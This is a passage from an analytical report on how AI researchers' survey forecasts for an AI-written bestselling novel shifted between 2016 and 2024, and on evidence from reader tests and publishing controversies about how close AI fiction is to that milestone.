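### Could the fall be chance?

Each milestone had between 27 and 51 answers in 2016 and between 25 and 45 in 2019, so some of the change could be due to who happened to answer.

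Zhang and colleagues tested for this with a randomisation test, which pools the respondents from both surveys, randomly splits them into a pretend 2016 group and a pretend 2019 group, and redraws the two combined curves. Repeating this many times shows how large a gap tends to appear when the survey year makes no difference. The p-value is the proportion of these random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one.

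The researchers measured the gap between the two curves in two ways. The Wasserstein metric is the total area between the curves over the century from 2019, so it picks up differences that persist for decades. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical distance between the curves in any one year, which was 55 percentage points for the novel.

| Milestone | p-value, Wasserstein | p-value, Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
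|---|---|---|
| Grouping images of unfamiliar objects | 0.0002 | 0.20 |
| Atari games | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| Putnam contest | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Bestselling novel | 0.055 | 0.07 |
| Assembling LEGO | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Publishable theorems | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Top 40 song | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Folding laundry | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Forecasts for three milestones changed significantly at the 5% level on the Wasserstein metric: grouping images, Atari games and the Putnam contest. Zhang and colleagues write that none changed significantly on the other statistic, but their table gives p = 0.010 for the Putnam contest, which is significant at the same level before any correction for multiple tests.

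Testing 18 milestones at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed, so some correction is necessary. Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 divided by 18, the next smallest below 0.05 divided by 17, and so on. Only the image-grouping and Atari results pass that test, and only on the Wasserstein metric.

The image-grouping result has the lowest p-value but is one of the least convincing. All of these tests use median parameters, and this is the milestone for which that method put the 2016 forecast far later than the typical respondent's answer. The expected date fell from 2035 to 2025 with median parameters, but by less than a year with mean probabilities.

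Shuffling people between the groups makes sense only if both groups answered the same question. They didn't, so a small p-value could reflect the new questions instead of a change of opinion.

Zhang and colleagues also combined all the milestones into a single test of whether anything had changed. The result depends on the statistic. With the Wasserstein metric, two ways of combining the p-values give about 0.003 and the third gives 0.066. With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the three results range from 0.17 to 0.55.

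The test compared groups of only 27 and 35 people, and was so weak that a shift of nearly 25 years in the novel's expected date still gave p = 0.055. These results therefore don't show that the date stayed the same. Considered alone, the 2019 survey makes it likely that the date did move earlier, but the size of the shift is very uncertain.

### The people who answered twice

Only 41 members of the panel sample gave usable milestone forecasts, spread over 18 milestones. One person forecast the bestselling novel in both 2016 and 2019. That person gave it a 50% chance of happening within 50 years in 2016 and within 70 years in 2019, while the cross-sectional sample's forecast became decades shorter.

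Five people forecast the hit song twice. Their combined date moved from 2027 to 2032 when calculated from median parameters, but stayed between 2032 and 2033 when calculated from mean probabilities. Seven people forecast the history essay twice, and their combined date moved from 2025 to 2034 using median parameters. Two people forecast the Putnam contest twice. One of them said in 2016 that AI would need 200 years to have a 50% chance of reaching this milestone, but in 2019 lowered the estimate to five years.

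No single milestone had enough pairs of forecasts to test, so Zhang and colleagues tested the milestones together. In the fixed-probabilities half, which supplied 58 pairs, the panel's forecasts moved later (p = 0.041). The researchers couldn't run this test on the other half because the periods in the question had changed. A randomisation test comparing the combined 2016 and 2019 curves found no significant difference (p = 0.68 on the Wasserstein metric and 0.63 on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic).

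The p-value of 0.041 is weak evidence that these researchers had become more pessimistic, because it comes from one of several tests and the stricter 2019 question alone could explain a modest delay. At the 50% point, the fixed-probabilities group's median wait became shorter for about half of the milestones.

The panel provides no evidence that people who had answered in 2016 generally moved their dates earlier. It provides little evidence about the three milestones with the large falls, because it has only one forecaster for the novel and two each for the Putnam contest and the theorems. The combined dates for the Putnam contest and the theorems did move earlier.

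### From 2022 to 2023

The 2022 and 2023 surveys are the most similar pair for which shifts in the expected dates have been published. AI Impacts asked the same questions and combined the answers the same way both times, and the wider pool of respondents in 2023 seems to have made little difference.

Grace and colleagues report that the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks common to both surveys and later for the other 11. On average, the 50% year moved 1.0 year earlier, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years across tasks. The surveys were fourteen months apart, so the average wait from the survey date shrank by about two years.

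If each task were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 would turn up about one time in nine, so the split alone is weak evidence of a general shift. The average shift is better evidence. Grace and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.18 years, although the usual formula for 32 tasks with a standard deviation of 2.0 gives about 0.35. The average of 1.0 year is more than two standard errors from zero on either figure. But each respondent answered several tasks, so the 32 shifts aren't independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

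Very small shifts in individual tasks are also best ignored. The researchers made minor changes to their code and data cleaning between publishing the 2022 and 2023 results, and these alone moved the 2022 date for HLMI by a year.

The chart ranks milestones by how much earlier their expected dates moved. Judging by that order, the novel's date moved the most among the nearer tasks. The dates for the Putnam contest and simple Python code also moved earlier by more than most, while those for assembling LEGO and folding laundry moved later.

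The novel's new date was probably 2030 or a little earlier. Grace and colleagues say that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Respondents gave those two milestones a 50% chance of being reached by 2045 and 2050, which were 22 and 27 years away.

### From 2016 to 2023

The trend toward earlier dates looks weaker when the 2023 results are compared with the 2016 survey. Grace and colleagues compare 18 tasks and find that three moved earlier and 15 moved later. They don't explain why they use only 18 of the 2016 survey's 32 tasks, but the 2019 survey also carried over 18. If they are the same 18, the three that moved earlier must be the novel, the Putnam contest and the theorems, because the 2023 dates for all three are much earlier than the 2016 dates.

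| Milestone | 2016 date and wait | 2023 date and wait | Change in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestselling novel | 2049 (33 years) | about 2030 (7 years) | about 19 years earlier |
| Putnam contest | 2050 (34 years) | by 2033 (up to 10 years) | at least 17 years earlier |
| Publishable theorems | 2060 (44 years) | 2045 (22 years) | 15 years earlier |

Many of the 15 later dates were almost unavoidable, so they don't necessarily reflect widespread disappointment. By mean probabilities, the dates forecast in 2016 were before 2027 for 13 of the 18 milestones. The 2023 respondents could only have moved one of these dates earlier by expecting the milestone within about three years. For Angry Birds and laundry, the date forecast in 2016 had already passed, so any new date had to be later.

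Only five of the 18 milestones had dates far enough away for a move earlier to be easy to see. Three of those dates moved earlier by 15 years or more. Of the other two, the date for writing down the equations that govern a virtual world moved from 2031 to 2035. The date for a Top 40 song must also have moved later if the count covers the same 18 milestones, which would put its 2023 forecast between 2028 and 2033.

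The forecast for imitating a particular artist, a separate milestone, was equally steady. Its 50% year was 2027 in the first survey. In the preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues list it among the tasks with at least an even chance of being achieved by 2028.

The three largest falls are probably mostly real, though regression to the mean may well have inflated them. These milestones also had the latest dates in 2016, when each date came from about 30 answers. An unusually late date from so small a sample is probably late partly by chance, and a new sample will tend to give an earlier one. But chance alone would explain the falls only if all three 2016 dates had been more than a decade too late. The much earlier 2023 dates are also less subject to chance, because each rests on about 250 answers.

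It's harder to say when the expected dates fell. For the theorems, the whole fall had apparently happened by 2019, when the date for achievement, based on mean probabilities, was 2042. The 2023 date for feasibility is 2045, which is later even though feasibility is the easier test and the task was worded the same way. The three-year difference may be noise, since the 2019 figure comes from only 40 people, but it isn't evidence that optimism about mathematical research grew after ChatGPT.

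The expected date for a bestselling novel written by AI moved from 2035 in 2019 to about 2030 in 2023. Experts may have changed their minds, or the date may have moved because the question went back to asking about feasibility, which is an easier test, and the survey results can't separate these two explanations.

### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts gives no dates for individual tasks in its short summary of the December 2024 survey, so the table at the start of this section stops at 2023. It describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but this refers to advanced AI in general and may not apply to novels or songs. The 2024 survey closely repeated the 2023 one, so its task dates would be the best comparison and would show whether the expected date for a bestselling novel kept moving earlier after its large shift in 2023.

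## What made researchers expect the milestones sooner

Zhang and colleagues describe the novel's earlier date in the 2019 forecast as "possibly reflecting transformer-based advances in natural language processing", but they don't test this explanation. They cite the paper that introduced BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in October 2018.

Zhang and colleagues didn't ask respondents to explain their forecasts, so the survey didn't record their reasons for expecting the milestones sooner. Each respondent gave only three probabilities or three numbers of years for a milestone. Most couldn't have explained a change of mind anyway, because only the panel sample had made an earlier forecast.

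In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked two questions that relate a little more directly to why the forecasts moved. Most respondents said their own area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. Respondents also estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. They thought cheaper computing had mattered most, and researcher effort and better algorithms least.

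The second result seems to count against the transformer, which is an algorithm, but it may understate the transformer's effect. The transformer's main advantage is how well it uses computing power, so respondents may have attributed part of its effect to computing power. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some respondents misread the question, because so many answered 0% or 100%. Neither question was about the milestones, so the cause of the earlier dates has to be inferred from which dates moved and when.

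### What transformers changed for text and sound

Before 2017, language models were usually recurrent networks, which compress all the text they have processed into a memory of fixed size. The network updates this memory thousands of times between the first page and the fifth, so a detail from the first page is usually lost before it can affect a sentence on the fifth. The transformer, introduced in 2017, compares words directly, so it can use a character's name from several paragraphs back as easily as the previous word.

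This works only within the context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at once. Long windows require a lot of computation, because doubling the length of a passage quadruples the number of comparisons between words. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had a window of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 750 English words. It could write several paragraphs that stayed on one subject, which earlier models rarely did. But a typical novel is more than a hundred times as long as that window, so by the fourth page GPT-2 could no longer use the text of the first.

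BERT is an odd choice of evidence for a milestone about writing, because it wasn't built to compose text. Google trained it to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap, which made it good at classifying passages and answering questions about them. GPT-2 seems more likely to have influenced forecasts about novels.

Sound is harder to generate than text because the sequences are much longer. A CD-quality recording has 44,100 samples per second, so a four-minute song has over ten million. OpenAI's MuseNet, released in April 2019, avoided the problem by using a transformer to predict notes instead of audio samples. It could compose four minutes of music for up to ten instruments, but the result was closer to a score than a recording and had no singer. Jukebox, which OpenAI released a year later, compressed recordings into a much shorter sequence of codes, trained transformers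 to predict the codes, and turned them back into sound. Its songs had recognisable singing, but they were noisy, took hours to generate and tended not to return to a chorus.

By autumn 2019, researchers had read convincing paragraphs by a transformer but hadn't heard one produce a complete pop recording. This fits the forecasts reasonably well, since the novel's date moved much further than the song's by either method. The song's date moved about eight years earlier by median parameters and not at all by mean probabilities.

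### Which models the respondents could have seen

| Date | Model | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| May to June 2016 | | First ESPAI |
| June 2017 | Transformer design published | |
| October 2018 | BERT | |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 (largest version released in November) | |
| April 2019 | MuseNet | |
| September to October 2019 | | 2019 survey |
| March 2020 | | Corrected version of the 2019 survey |
| April 2020 | Jukebox | |
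| May 2020 | GPT-3 | |
| December 2021 | Gopher | |
| June to August 2022 | | Second ESPAI |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | |
| October 2023 | | Third ESPAI |
| December 2024 | | Fourth ESPAI |

GPT-3 and Jukebox came out after the last answers to the 2019 survey, so they can't have influenced it. Zhang and colleagues published the results in June 2022 and discuss GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher as signs of progress in language processing, but the respondents had seen neither model. If transformers made the respondents more optimistic about novels, they were extrapolating from models that could produce about a page of text.

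### Did the language tasks move together?

Between 2016 and 2019, only three forecast dates clearly moved earlier by more than a decade: those for the novel, the Putnam contest and publishable theorems. All three are writing tasks that don't require a robot, which is the best evidence for the transformer explanation.

The two mathematics milestones are weaker evidence than they seem that progress in language models moved the forecasts. No language model of 2019 came close to solving competition problems, and GPT-2 was unreliable at ordinary arithmetic. A researcher could have guessed that language models would one day handle proofs, but that is a much bigger extrapolation than expecting a model that writes good paragraphs to eventually write good chapters.

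Other language tasks are a better test of this explanation. The history essay, translation and telephone banking all depend mostly on language, yet their forecast dates moved slightly later under both methods of combining forecasts. Translation fits the explanation especially poorly, because it was the main task Google's researchers used to demonstrate the transformer in 2017.

Some drift to later dates was to be expected, as with Angry Birds, because these dates were already close in 2016. Interpolating between the published 25%, 50% and 75% years gives a rough estimate of how far the 2016 dates would have moved if respondents had learned only that AI still couldn't do the tasks by autumn 2019. The table compares these adjusted dates with the 2019 forecasts, using the mean probabilities method.

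| Milestone | 2016 date | 2016 date, adjusted | 2019 date | Cut in the adjusted wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestselling novel | 2049 | 2051 | 2035 | about 50% |
| Putnam contest | 2050 | 2053 | 2032 | about 65% |
| Publishable theorems | 2060 | 2062 | 2042 | about 50% |
| History essay | 2026 | 2030 | 2026 | about 35% |
| Top 40 song | 2028 | 2032 | 2028 | about 35% |
| Translation | 2024 | 2028 | 2026 | about 25% |
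| Telephone banking | 2025 | 2028 | 2026 | about 20% |
| Assembling LEGO | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 | about 25% |
| Folding laundry | 2022 | 2028 | 2026 | about 25% |

On this measure, the 2019 respondents were more optimistic about every task in the table. But their optimism rose no more for translation and telephone banking than for LEGO and laundry, which transformers had not helped with by 2019. The figures are rough and each is based on a few dozen answers, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, they don't suggest that optimism rose more for language tasks in general, so if transformers changed researchers' forecasts, they mainly changed the one for the novel.

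Atari games are a stronger counterexample than LEGO. The change in the Atari forecast remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, and the task has nothing to do with language. The LEGO date moved earlier under only one of the two methods. Researchers evidently revised some of their views for reasons unrelated to transformers.

### The distant dates moved most

The novel, the Putnam contest and the theorems also had the three latest dates in the 2016 survey, by either method, among the 18 milestones that Zhang and colleagues repeated.

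By median parameters, how far away a milestone seemed in 2016 almost always predicted whether its date would move earlier or later. Whether the task involved language was a much weaker predictor. All 11 milestones with a 2016 date after 2030 moved earlier, including those involving novels, mathematics, image recognition, video games and LEGO. Of the seven with a date before 2027, five moved later and two moved earlier by less than two years.

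Regression to the mean for the distant dates and the usual drift for the near ones could produce this pattern even if nobody had learned anything about transformers. The shorter periods in the 2019 fixed-years framing may also have made the distant dates earlier.

The change of periods can't be the whole explanation, because half of the respondents never saw the periods, and their median forecast for the novel still fell from 30 years to 15. But the survey had no milestone that was both distant in 2016 and clearly unrelated to language or mathematics, so the data can't show whether researchers expected the novel sooner because writing a novel involves language or because the 2016 forecast was so distant.

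### The HLMI forecasts as a comparison

The forecasts for high-level machine intelligence provide a way to check whether researchers had simply become more optimistic about everything.

| Survey | 50% year for HLMI | Wait from the survey | 50% year for the novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2049 |
| 2019 | 2060 | about 40 years | 2035 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 years | mid-2030s or later |
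| 2023 | 2047 | about 24 years | about 2030 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | |

The 2019 figure uses median parameters and a looser definition of HLMI. Zhang and colleagues got 2058 when they applied the same method to the 2016 answers, so the date hadn't moved earlier by that calculation either. AI Impacts first reported 2059 for 2022 and later revised it to 2060. The 2024 figure comes from Portfolio.

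Between 2016 and 2019, the expected date for the novel moved at least 15 years earlier, while the date for HLMI did not change. The looser definition of HLMI used in 2019 should have produced an earlier date, so researchers' underlying view had, if anything, become slightly more cautious. A general shift toward shorter timelines is therefore a poor explanation for the 2019 milestone dates.

The two results are consistent. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on whichever task comes last, and progress on novels needn't affect it. It's more surprising that progress on mathematics didn't affect it. In 2016, the dates for publishable theorems and HLMI were a year apart. By 2019, the date for theorems had moved 18 years earlier, while the date for HLMI hadn't changed. Either researchers thought something else was now the obstacle or, more likely, they answered the two questions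 without comparing them.

Zhang and colleagues found some support for the second possibility. They checked whether respondents who expected HLMI early also expected the milestones early, using 782 milestone forecasts from 266 people and adjusting for differences in difficulty between milestones. Respondents who predicted twice as long a wait for HLMI predicted waits only about 5% longer for the milestones. This difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.695, or 0.785 in a second version of the model).

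A modest relationship could still exist. The margin of error runs from milestone waits about 16% shorter to about 31% longer for each doubling of the HLMI wait, and noisy answers would hide part of any real relationship. But if general optimism or pessimism had driven people's answers, the relationship should have been clearer, so researchers seem to have judged the milestones largely independently of their general outlook.

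The panel sample's HLMI forecasts are also hard to reconcile with a general rise in optimism. For the 49 people who answered both times, the combined date based on median parameters moved from 2062 to 2076, though the difference between the two curves wasn't statistically significant (p is about 0.1). In the fixed-years half, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, and a test on that half found a shift towards later dates (p = 0.026). The other half showed no detectable change.

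These researchers had seen BERT and GPT-2 released, but as a group they hadn't become more optimistic about HLMI or moved their milestone dates earlier. It is therefore doubtful that transformers had changed researchers' general outlook by 2019. Only one of the group forecast the novel twice, so there is very little evidence about that milestone.

### Different people and different questions

Most of the people who answered in 2019 hadn't answered in 2016, so the later sample may have contained more people who expected AI to write a bestselling novel soon. For example, researchers with a first degree from Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner, and their share rose from roughly a third to 39% of the respondents whose background Zhang and colleagues could establish. But a change that small couldn't bring a date forward by 15 years unless the groups disagreed enormously.

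The stable HLMI date can't show that the two samples held similar views about novels, because the 2019 answers show no link between optimism about HLMI and optimism about milestones. The 2019 respondents could have been unusually optimistic about milestones without giving an earlier date for HLMI.

The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that different question wordings produce very different answers. Either problem can make every date in a series too early or too late, but it can move the dates between surveys only if the selection of researchers or the wording changes.

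The wording changed in 2019, but the main change made the test stricter, which should have moved the dates later, not earlier. Chance is a more plausible alternative explanation, because so few people answered the question about the novel in either year.

The evidence that transformers moved the 2019 forecasts is weak. They probably contributed something to the novel's earlier date, since GPT-2 was the most obvious advance in machine writing between the two surveys. But forecasts for the other language tasks didn't move in the same way, and much of the change in the novel's date could be due to small samples and how far off the original date was.

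### What happened after ChatGPT

The evidence that language models moved the forecasts is much stronger for 2022 to 2023. When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results, it said that the expected wait for a bestselling novel had fallen by more than half in fourteen months, and that the novel was now expected in about 2030. That was a little over six years away, so the 2022 respondents must have expected the novel in the mid-2030s or later.

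The change of test can't explain this drop, because AI Impacts asked about feasibility both times. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because about 250 people answered in 2023 and the forecast for the novel moved more than those for other near-term milestones. The drop happened just when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

The forecasts from 2019 to 2022 are more puzzling. In that period OpenAI released GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) as GPT-2 and wrote far better prose. Most machine-learning researchers probably knew about it. Yet the 2022 date for the novel was about the same as the 2019 date or later, even though the 2022 question used an easier test. The date for HLMI didn't move either. This suggests that researchers didn't revise their forecasts whenever a better language model appeared.

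One possible reason is that people respond more to systems they use than to papers they read. Another is public attention. Grace and colleagues point out that in the year before the 2023 survey, a string of new chatbots came out, two open letters about the dangers of AI were widely signed, and several countries took their first steps towards regulation. Researchers who heard about AI every week from politicians and relatives may have concluded that all the milestones were closer.

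AI improved and drew more attention at the same time, so timing alone can't show which one made researchers expect the milestones sooner. Differences between tasks help a little. General excitement should have made robots seem closer too, but that year researchers gave later dates than before for folding laundry and assembling LEGO. They were still distinguishing between what chatbots had shown they could do and what they hadn't.

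Long-term forecasts in general also moved earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected wait fell by about a third for both HLMI and full automation of labour, meaning machines that could take over every occupation. The year by which respondents gave full automation of labour a 50% chance moved from 2164 to 2116. The date for fully automating the job of AI researcher came forward by about 25 years. These shifts are much larger than the one-year average for the individual tasks, though many of the tasks were already expected so soon that their dates could not move far.

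The expected wait for HLMI fell by 12 years both among respondents who named years and among those who gave probabilities, so the fall is probably not an artefact of how people were asked. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported waits of 29 years from the first group and 46 years from the second. A year later, the waits were 17 and 34 years. For full automation, Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who named years and found it statistically significant (p = 0.0052).

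The later dates again moved the most. The year with a 10% chance of HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027, while the 50% year moved 13 years earlier. Some researchers had long thought that HLMI might come soon, and the year of ChatGPT's release seems mainly to have reduced the number who thought it was very far away.

A general shift toward earlier forecasts explains part of the fall in the expected wait for a bestselling novel in 2023, though it was a poor explanation in 2019. The wait for the novel fell by more than half, while the waits for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation fell by a third and the date for laundry moved later. Most likely, researchers became more optimistic about AI as a whole and especially about writing.

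The HLMI date fell by another five years in 2024, to 2042, and the date for full automation fell to 2098. ChatGPT was two years old by then, and if researchers had only been briefly excited, their dates would probably have moved later again. The further fall suggests a lasting change of view, though it doesn't show whether better models or continuing publicity sustained it.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

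Some of the data needed to test whether language models moved the forecasts already exist. AI Impacts published the anonymised answers to its 2022 survey, so anyone can compare them with the 2016 answers task by task. The two questionnaires were nearly identical, and the comparison would cover the years of BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 but exclude ChatGPT and the changed test of 2019. If language models had moved the forecasts before the models became famous, the expected dates for language tasks should have moved earlier by more than those for robotics tasks that were forecast to be equally far off in 2016.

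Comparing respondents by field would also help show whether technical progress or publicity changed their minds. Specialists in language processing presumably understood GPT-2 and GPT-3 better than robotics researchers did, so their dates for the novel should have fallen first if technical progress was the cause. If publicity was the cause, everyone's dates should have fallen together after ChatGPT.

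A larger panel would deal with the problem of different respondents. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly asks experts the same questions, and sometimes an important result comes out while a survey is open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026 and asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability. On 8 May, near the end of the survey period, the research organisation METR added a much stronger model to the relevant benchmark. Comparing answers from before and after that day would show how much a single result changes forecasts, if early and late respondents are otherwise alike.

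An experiment would give clearer evidence of why forecasts change. Before asking when AI will write a bestselling novel, the survey organisers could show a random half of respondents a long story by a current model. After the forecast, they could ask everyone for the main reason behind their date. The difference between the two groups' dates would measure the effect of seeing what a model can write. The experiment wouldn't show what researchers were thinking in 2019, and people don't always report their own reasons reliably. But it would help explain the next change in forecasts better than timing alone could.

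## How close AI is to a bestselling novel

As of late November 2026, no novel openly credited to an AI appears to have reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. It is harder to tell whether a novel with undisclosed AI authorship has. In August, a romance that academics suspected of being partly machine-written was the top hardcover novel on another national list, but nobody has proved the suspicion.

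### What gets a book onto the list

The New York Times bestseller list ranks books by weekly sales. Retailers with thousands of locations report their sales to the newspaper in confidence. According to an *Esquire* article that beSpacific excerpted, the week runs from Sunday to Saturday, and the newspaper keeps the retailers' names secret so that nobody can pressure them or game the list.

The *New York Times* bestseller lists aren't a simple count. In HowStuffWorks' *The Non-science Behind The New York Times Best Sellers List*, a spokesperson for the newspaper calls them its best assessment of which books are most broadly popular. The Hustle's *The murky math of the New York Times bestsellers list* notes that *USA Today* uses another method and gets a different list. The *Times* also excludes e-books sold by only one retailer, including many of the self-published romances on Amazon's Kindle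 store.

The newspaper doesn't publish a minimum sales figure. People in publishing often say that 5,000 to 10,000 copies in a week will earn a low place, depending on the competition. The top places can require far more. In one week in late summer 2025, the leading new hardcover sold 54,516 print copies and the next one 17,243, according to Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Fiction* (2025). A book therefore needs many buyers in the same week, which is easier if the publisher has already distributed it widely to shops. For one day in August 2026, Publishers Weekly's *The On Sale Calendar* listed announced printings of 750,000 copies for a fantasy novel by Carissa Broadbent and 250,000 for a thriller by Lisa Gardner.

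A known name helps too. *Beware the anti-A.I. stampede* (Bransford, 2026) gives the top five novels on the combined print and e-book list for a week in March, including one by Andy Weir and one that the actress Viola Davis wrote with James Patterson. In 2013, J. K. Rowling published a detective novel as Robert Galbraith. It had sold about 1,500 hardback copies in Britain before a newspaper revealed that she had written it, and it then went to the top of the bestseller lists with no change to the text.

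An AI could write a good commercial novel and sell almost no copies, while a weak novel with a famous name on the cover could make the bestseller list. Unknown authors sometimes make the list without a big publisher's help, usually because readers recommend their books on TikTok. This is the most likely route for an AI-written novel because no editor has to approve it.

### Blind tests of short passages

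In a blind comparison, readers choose between two passages without knowing who wrote them, so reputation and marketing can't affect the choice. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a large, preregistered comparison of this kind.

Researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and asked them to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same brief, with 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen in the passage. For a second round, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors from the original 50.

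The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then judged the passages, though no writer judged their own. They chose which passage in each pair was better written and which was closer to the original author's style. The table shows how often they chose the AI's passage.

| Judgement | Readers | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better written | Trained writers | about 27% | 58% |
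| Better written | General public | about 57% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style | Trained writers | about 29% | 74% |
| Closer to the author's style | General public | about 51% | 80% |

The published odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than these percentages do. Trained writers judging the quality of the fine-tuned models' passages chose the AI 58% of the time, which is odds of about 1.4 to 1, but the published odds ratio is 1.87. That ratio seems to divide the odds of choosing the AI's passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. The table's percentages for models given only instructions undo this squaring. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained writers' preference for human work over those models' work as six- to eightfold, but the ordinary odds are between 2.5 and 3 to 1.

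Even so, fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference. They had rejected the AI's prose about three times out of four, but favoured it 58% of the time after fine-tuning. The confidence interval for the 58% runs from about 52% to 63%, so their preference for the fine-tuned models may be slight. The public's opinion matters more for a bestseller, and members of the public favoured the AI's prose even before fine-tuning and clearly preferred it afterwards.

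Fine-tuning seems to have worked mainly by removing the habits that make AI prose recognisable, such as frequent clichés. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author. The writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, but they would have delivered a finished novel.

The experiment was probably easier for the AI than writing a novel would be. The brief set out what happened in each passage, so neither side had to invent a plot. The human writers were also imitating someone else for $75 a passage, which isn't what they train to do, and they might have done better in their own voices. On the other hand, all three models date from 2024, and their makers have replaced them several times since.

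In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a later experiment with much the same results, ordinary readers preferred AI imitations of acclaimed authors to imitations by trained writers. Experts strongly preferred the human versions at first, but their preference reversed after the researchers fine-tuned the models. In interviews afterwards, many of the writers argued that the value of writing lies in the process and the intention behind it, which may be right, but bestseller lists are based only on sales.

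Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. These readers chose to take the quiz, so they don't represent book buyers in general, but the result is close to the experiment's 57%.

*The Economist* was less impressed after it had four companies' chatbots write versions of its own articles and compared 1.2 million words of human and machine prose. The AI prose was often formulaic and lacked lucidity and elegance, according to *How to spot AI writing*, the Hindustan Times reprint of the article. But *The Economist* was comparing journalism, not novels, and many bestselling novels are formulaic too.

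### From a passage to a whole book

A typical novel is about 200 times as long as the passages in these experiments. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025, without testing it, that a language model couldn't yet sustain coherence, theme and plot over thousands of words by itself, though they expected this to change. They also thought a person could already build a full-length book by steering a model through one short passage after another.

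AI can now easily produce enough words for a novel. The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots* describes Coral Hart, a romance writer who produced more than 200 novels with AI in a year. One of her programs generated a complete novel in about 45 minutes while she was on a video call with a reporter. Memory is less of an obstacle than it was for GPT-2, since Gemini 1.5 Pro could already process several novels' worth of text at once. But a model with access to the early chapters won't necessarily use them well when writing later ones.

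Hart finds that chatbots are bad at building romantic tension slowly. When she asks for a love scene, the model usually goes straight to the obvious climax, and it reuses stock phrases such as hammering hearts. This is a serious weakness in a romance, where much of the pleasure is in the delay. Comparing 450-word passages can't reveal this weakness, because passages that short don't make the reader wait.

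Repetition is also much easier to notice in a long book. *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard that many readers believe an AI wrote, uses "sharp" or "sharply" 159 times in 247 pages, or about twice every three pages, according to The Week's *When bots write books*. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* adds that the *New York Times* found gaps in logic and too many melodramatic adjectives. These are real faults, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because people partly inferred the AI's involvement from them and plenty of human authors also overuse a favourite word.

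Sameness across books is a different problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research in which writers who relied on AI produced a less varied body of stories. Will Oremus notes in an *Atlantic* article (published in Arabic translation by Annabaa as *أول رواية مكتوبة بالذكاء الاصطناعي تدخل قوائم الأكثر مبيعًا؟*) that a suspicious number of new books on Amazon have main characters with the same names. Such sameness would hurt someone trying to sell a thousand AI novels more than someone trying to sell one, since most readers of a single book won't have seen the others.

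Hart's income suggests that ordinary AI novels are far from the bestseller lists. The Decoder reports that she earned six figures from her 200-odd books, so the average book brought in less than $5,000. But she was aiming for volume and seems to have spent little time on each book, so her results don't show what someone could do by spending a year on one.

### Bestsellers and big deals under suspicion

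AI writing is already common among self-published books. The *Atlantic* article describes a study that ran more than 14,000 randomly chosen Kindle books through Pangram, a program that detects AI text, and found that a fifth were more than 25% AI-written. The Week cites a National Bureau of Economic Research study that found at least some AI text in about half of the books published in 2025 and sold on Amazon, up from 23% in 2023.

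Few of these books sell well. Some have convinced a large publisher or a large readership, but in each of those cases how much the AI contributed is in dispute.

*Shy Girl* was the first to cause a scandal. Ballard self-published it in February 2025, and Hachette, one of the largest publishing groups, published it in Britain that November. In March 2026, Hachette cancelled the American edition planned for May and discontinued the British one. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Hachette did this a day after the *New York Times* presented it with evidence of AI use. Pangram's founder had estimated that 78% of the text was AI-generated.

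Ballard denies using AI and says that an acquaintance she hired as an editor may have done so without her knowledge. If so, a person wrote the story and an AI rewrote much of the prose. The book was not a bestseller. Rowe reports in *'Femgore' horror novel pulled from shelves* that it sold just under 1,900 print copies in Britain. But it attracted nearly 5,000 ratings on Goodreads, a site for readers' reviews, averaging 3.5 stars out of five. The professionals at Hachette also thought it worth buying.

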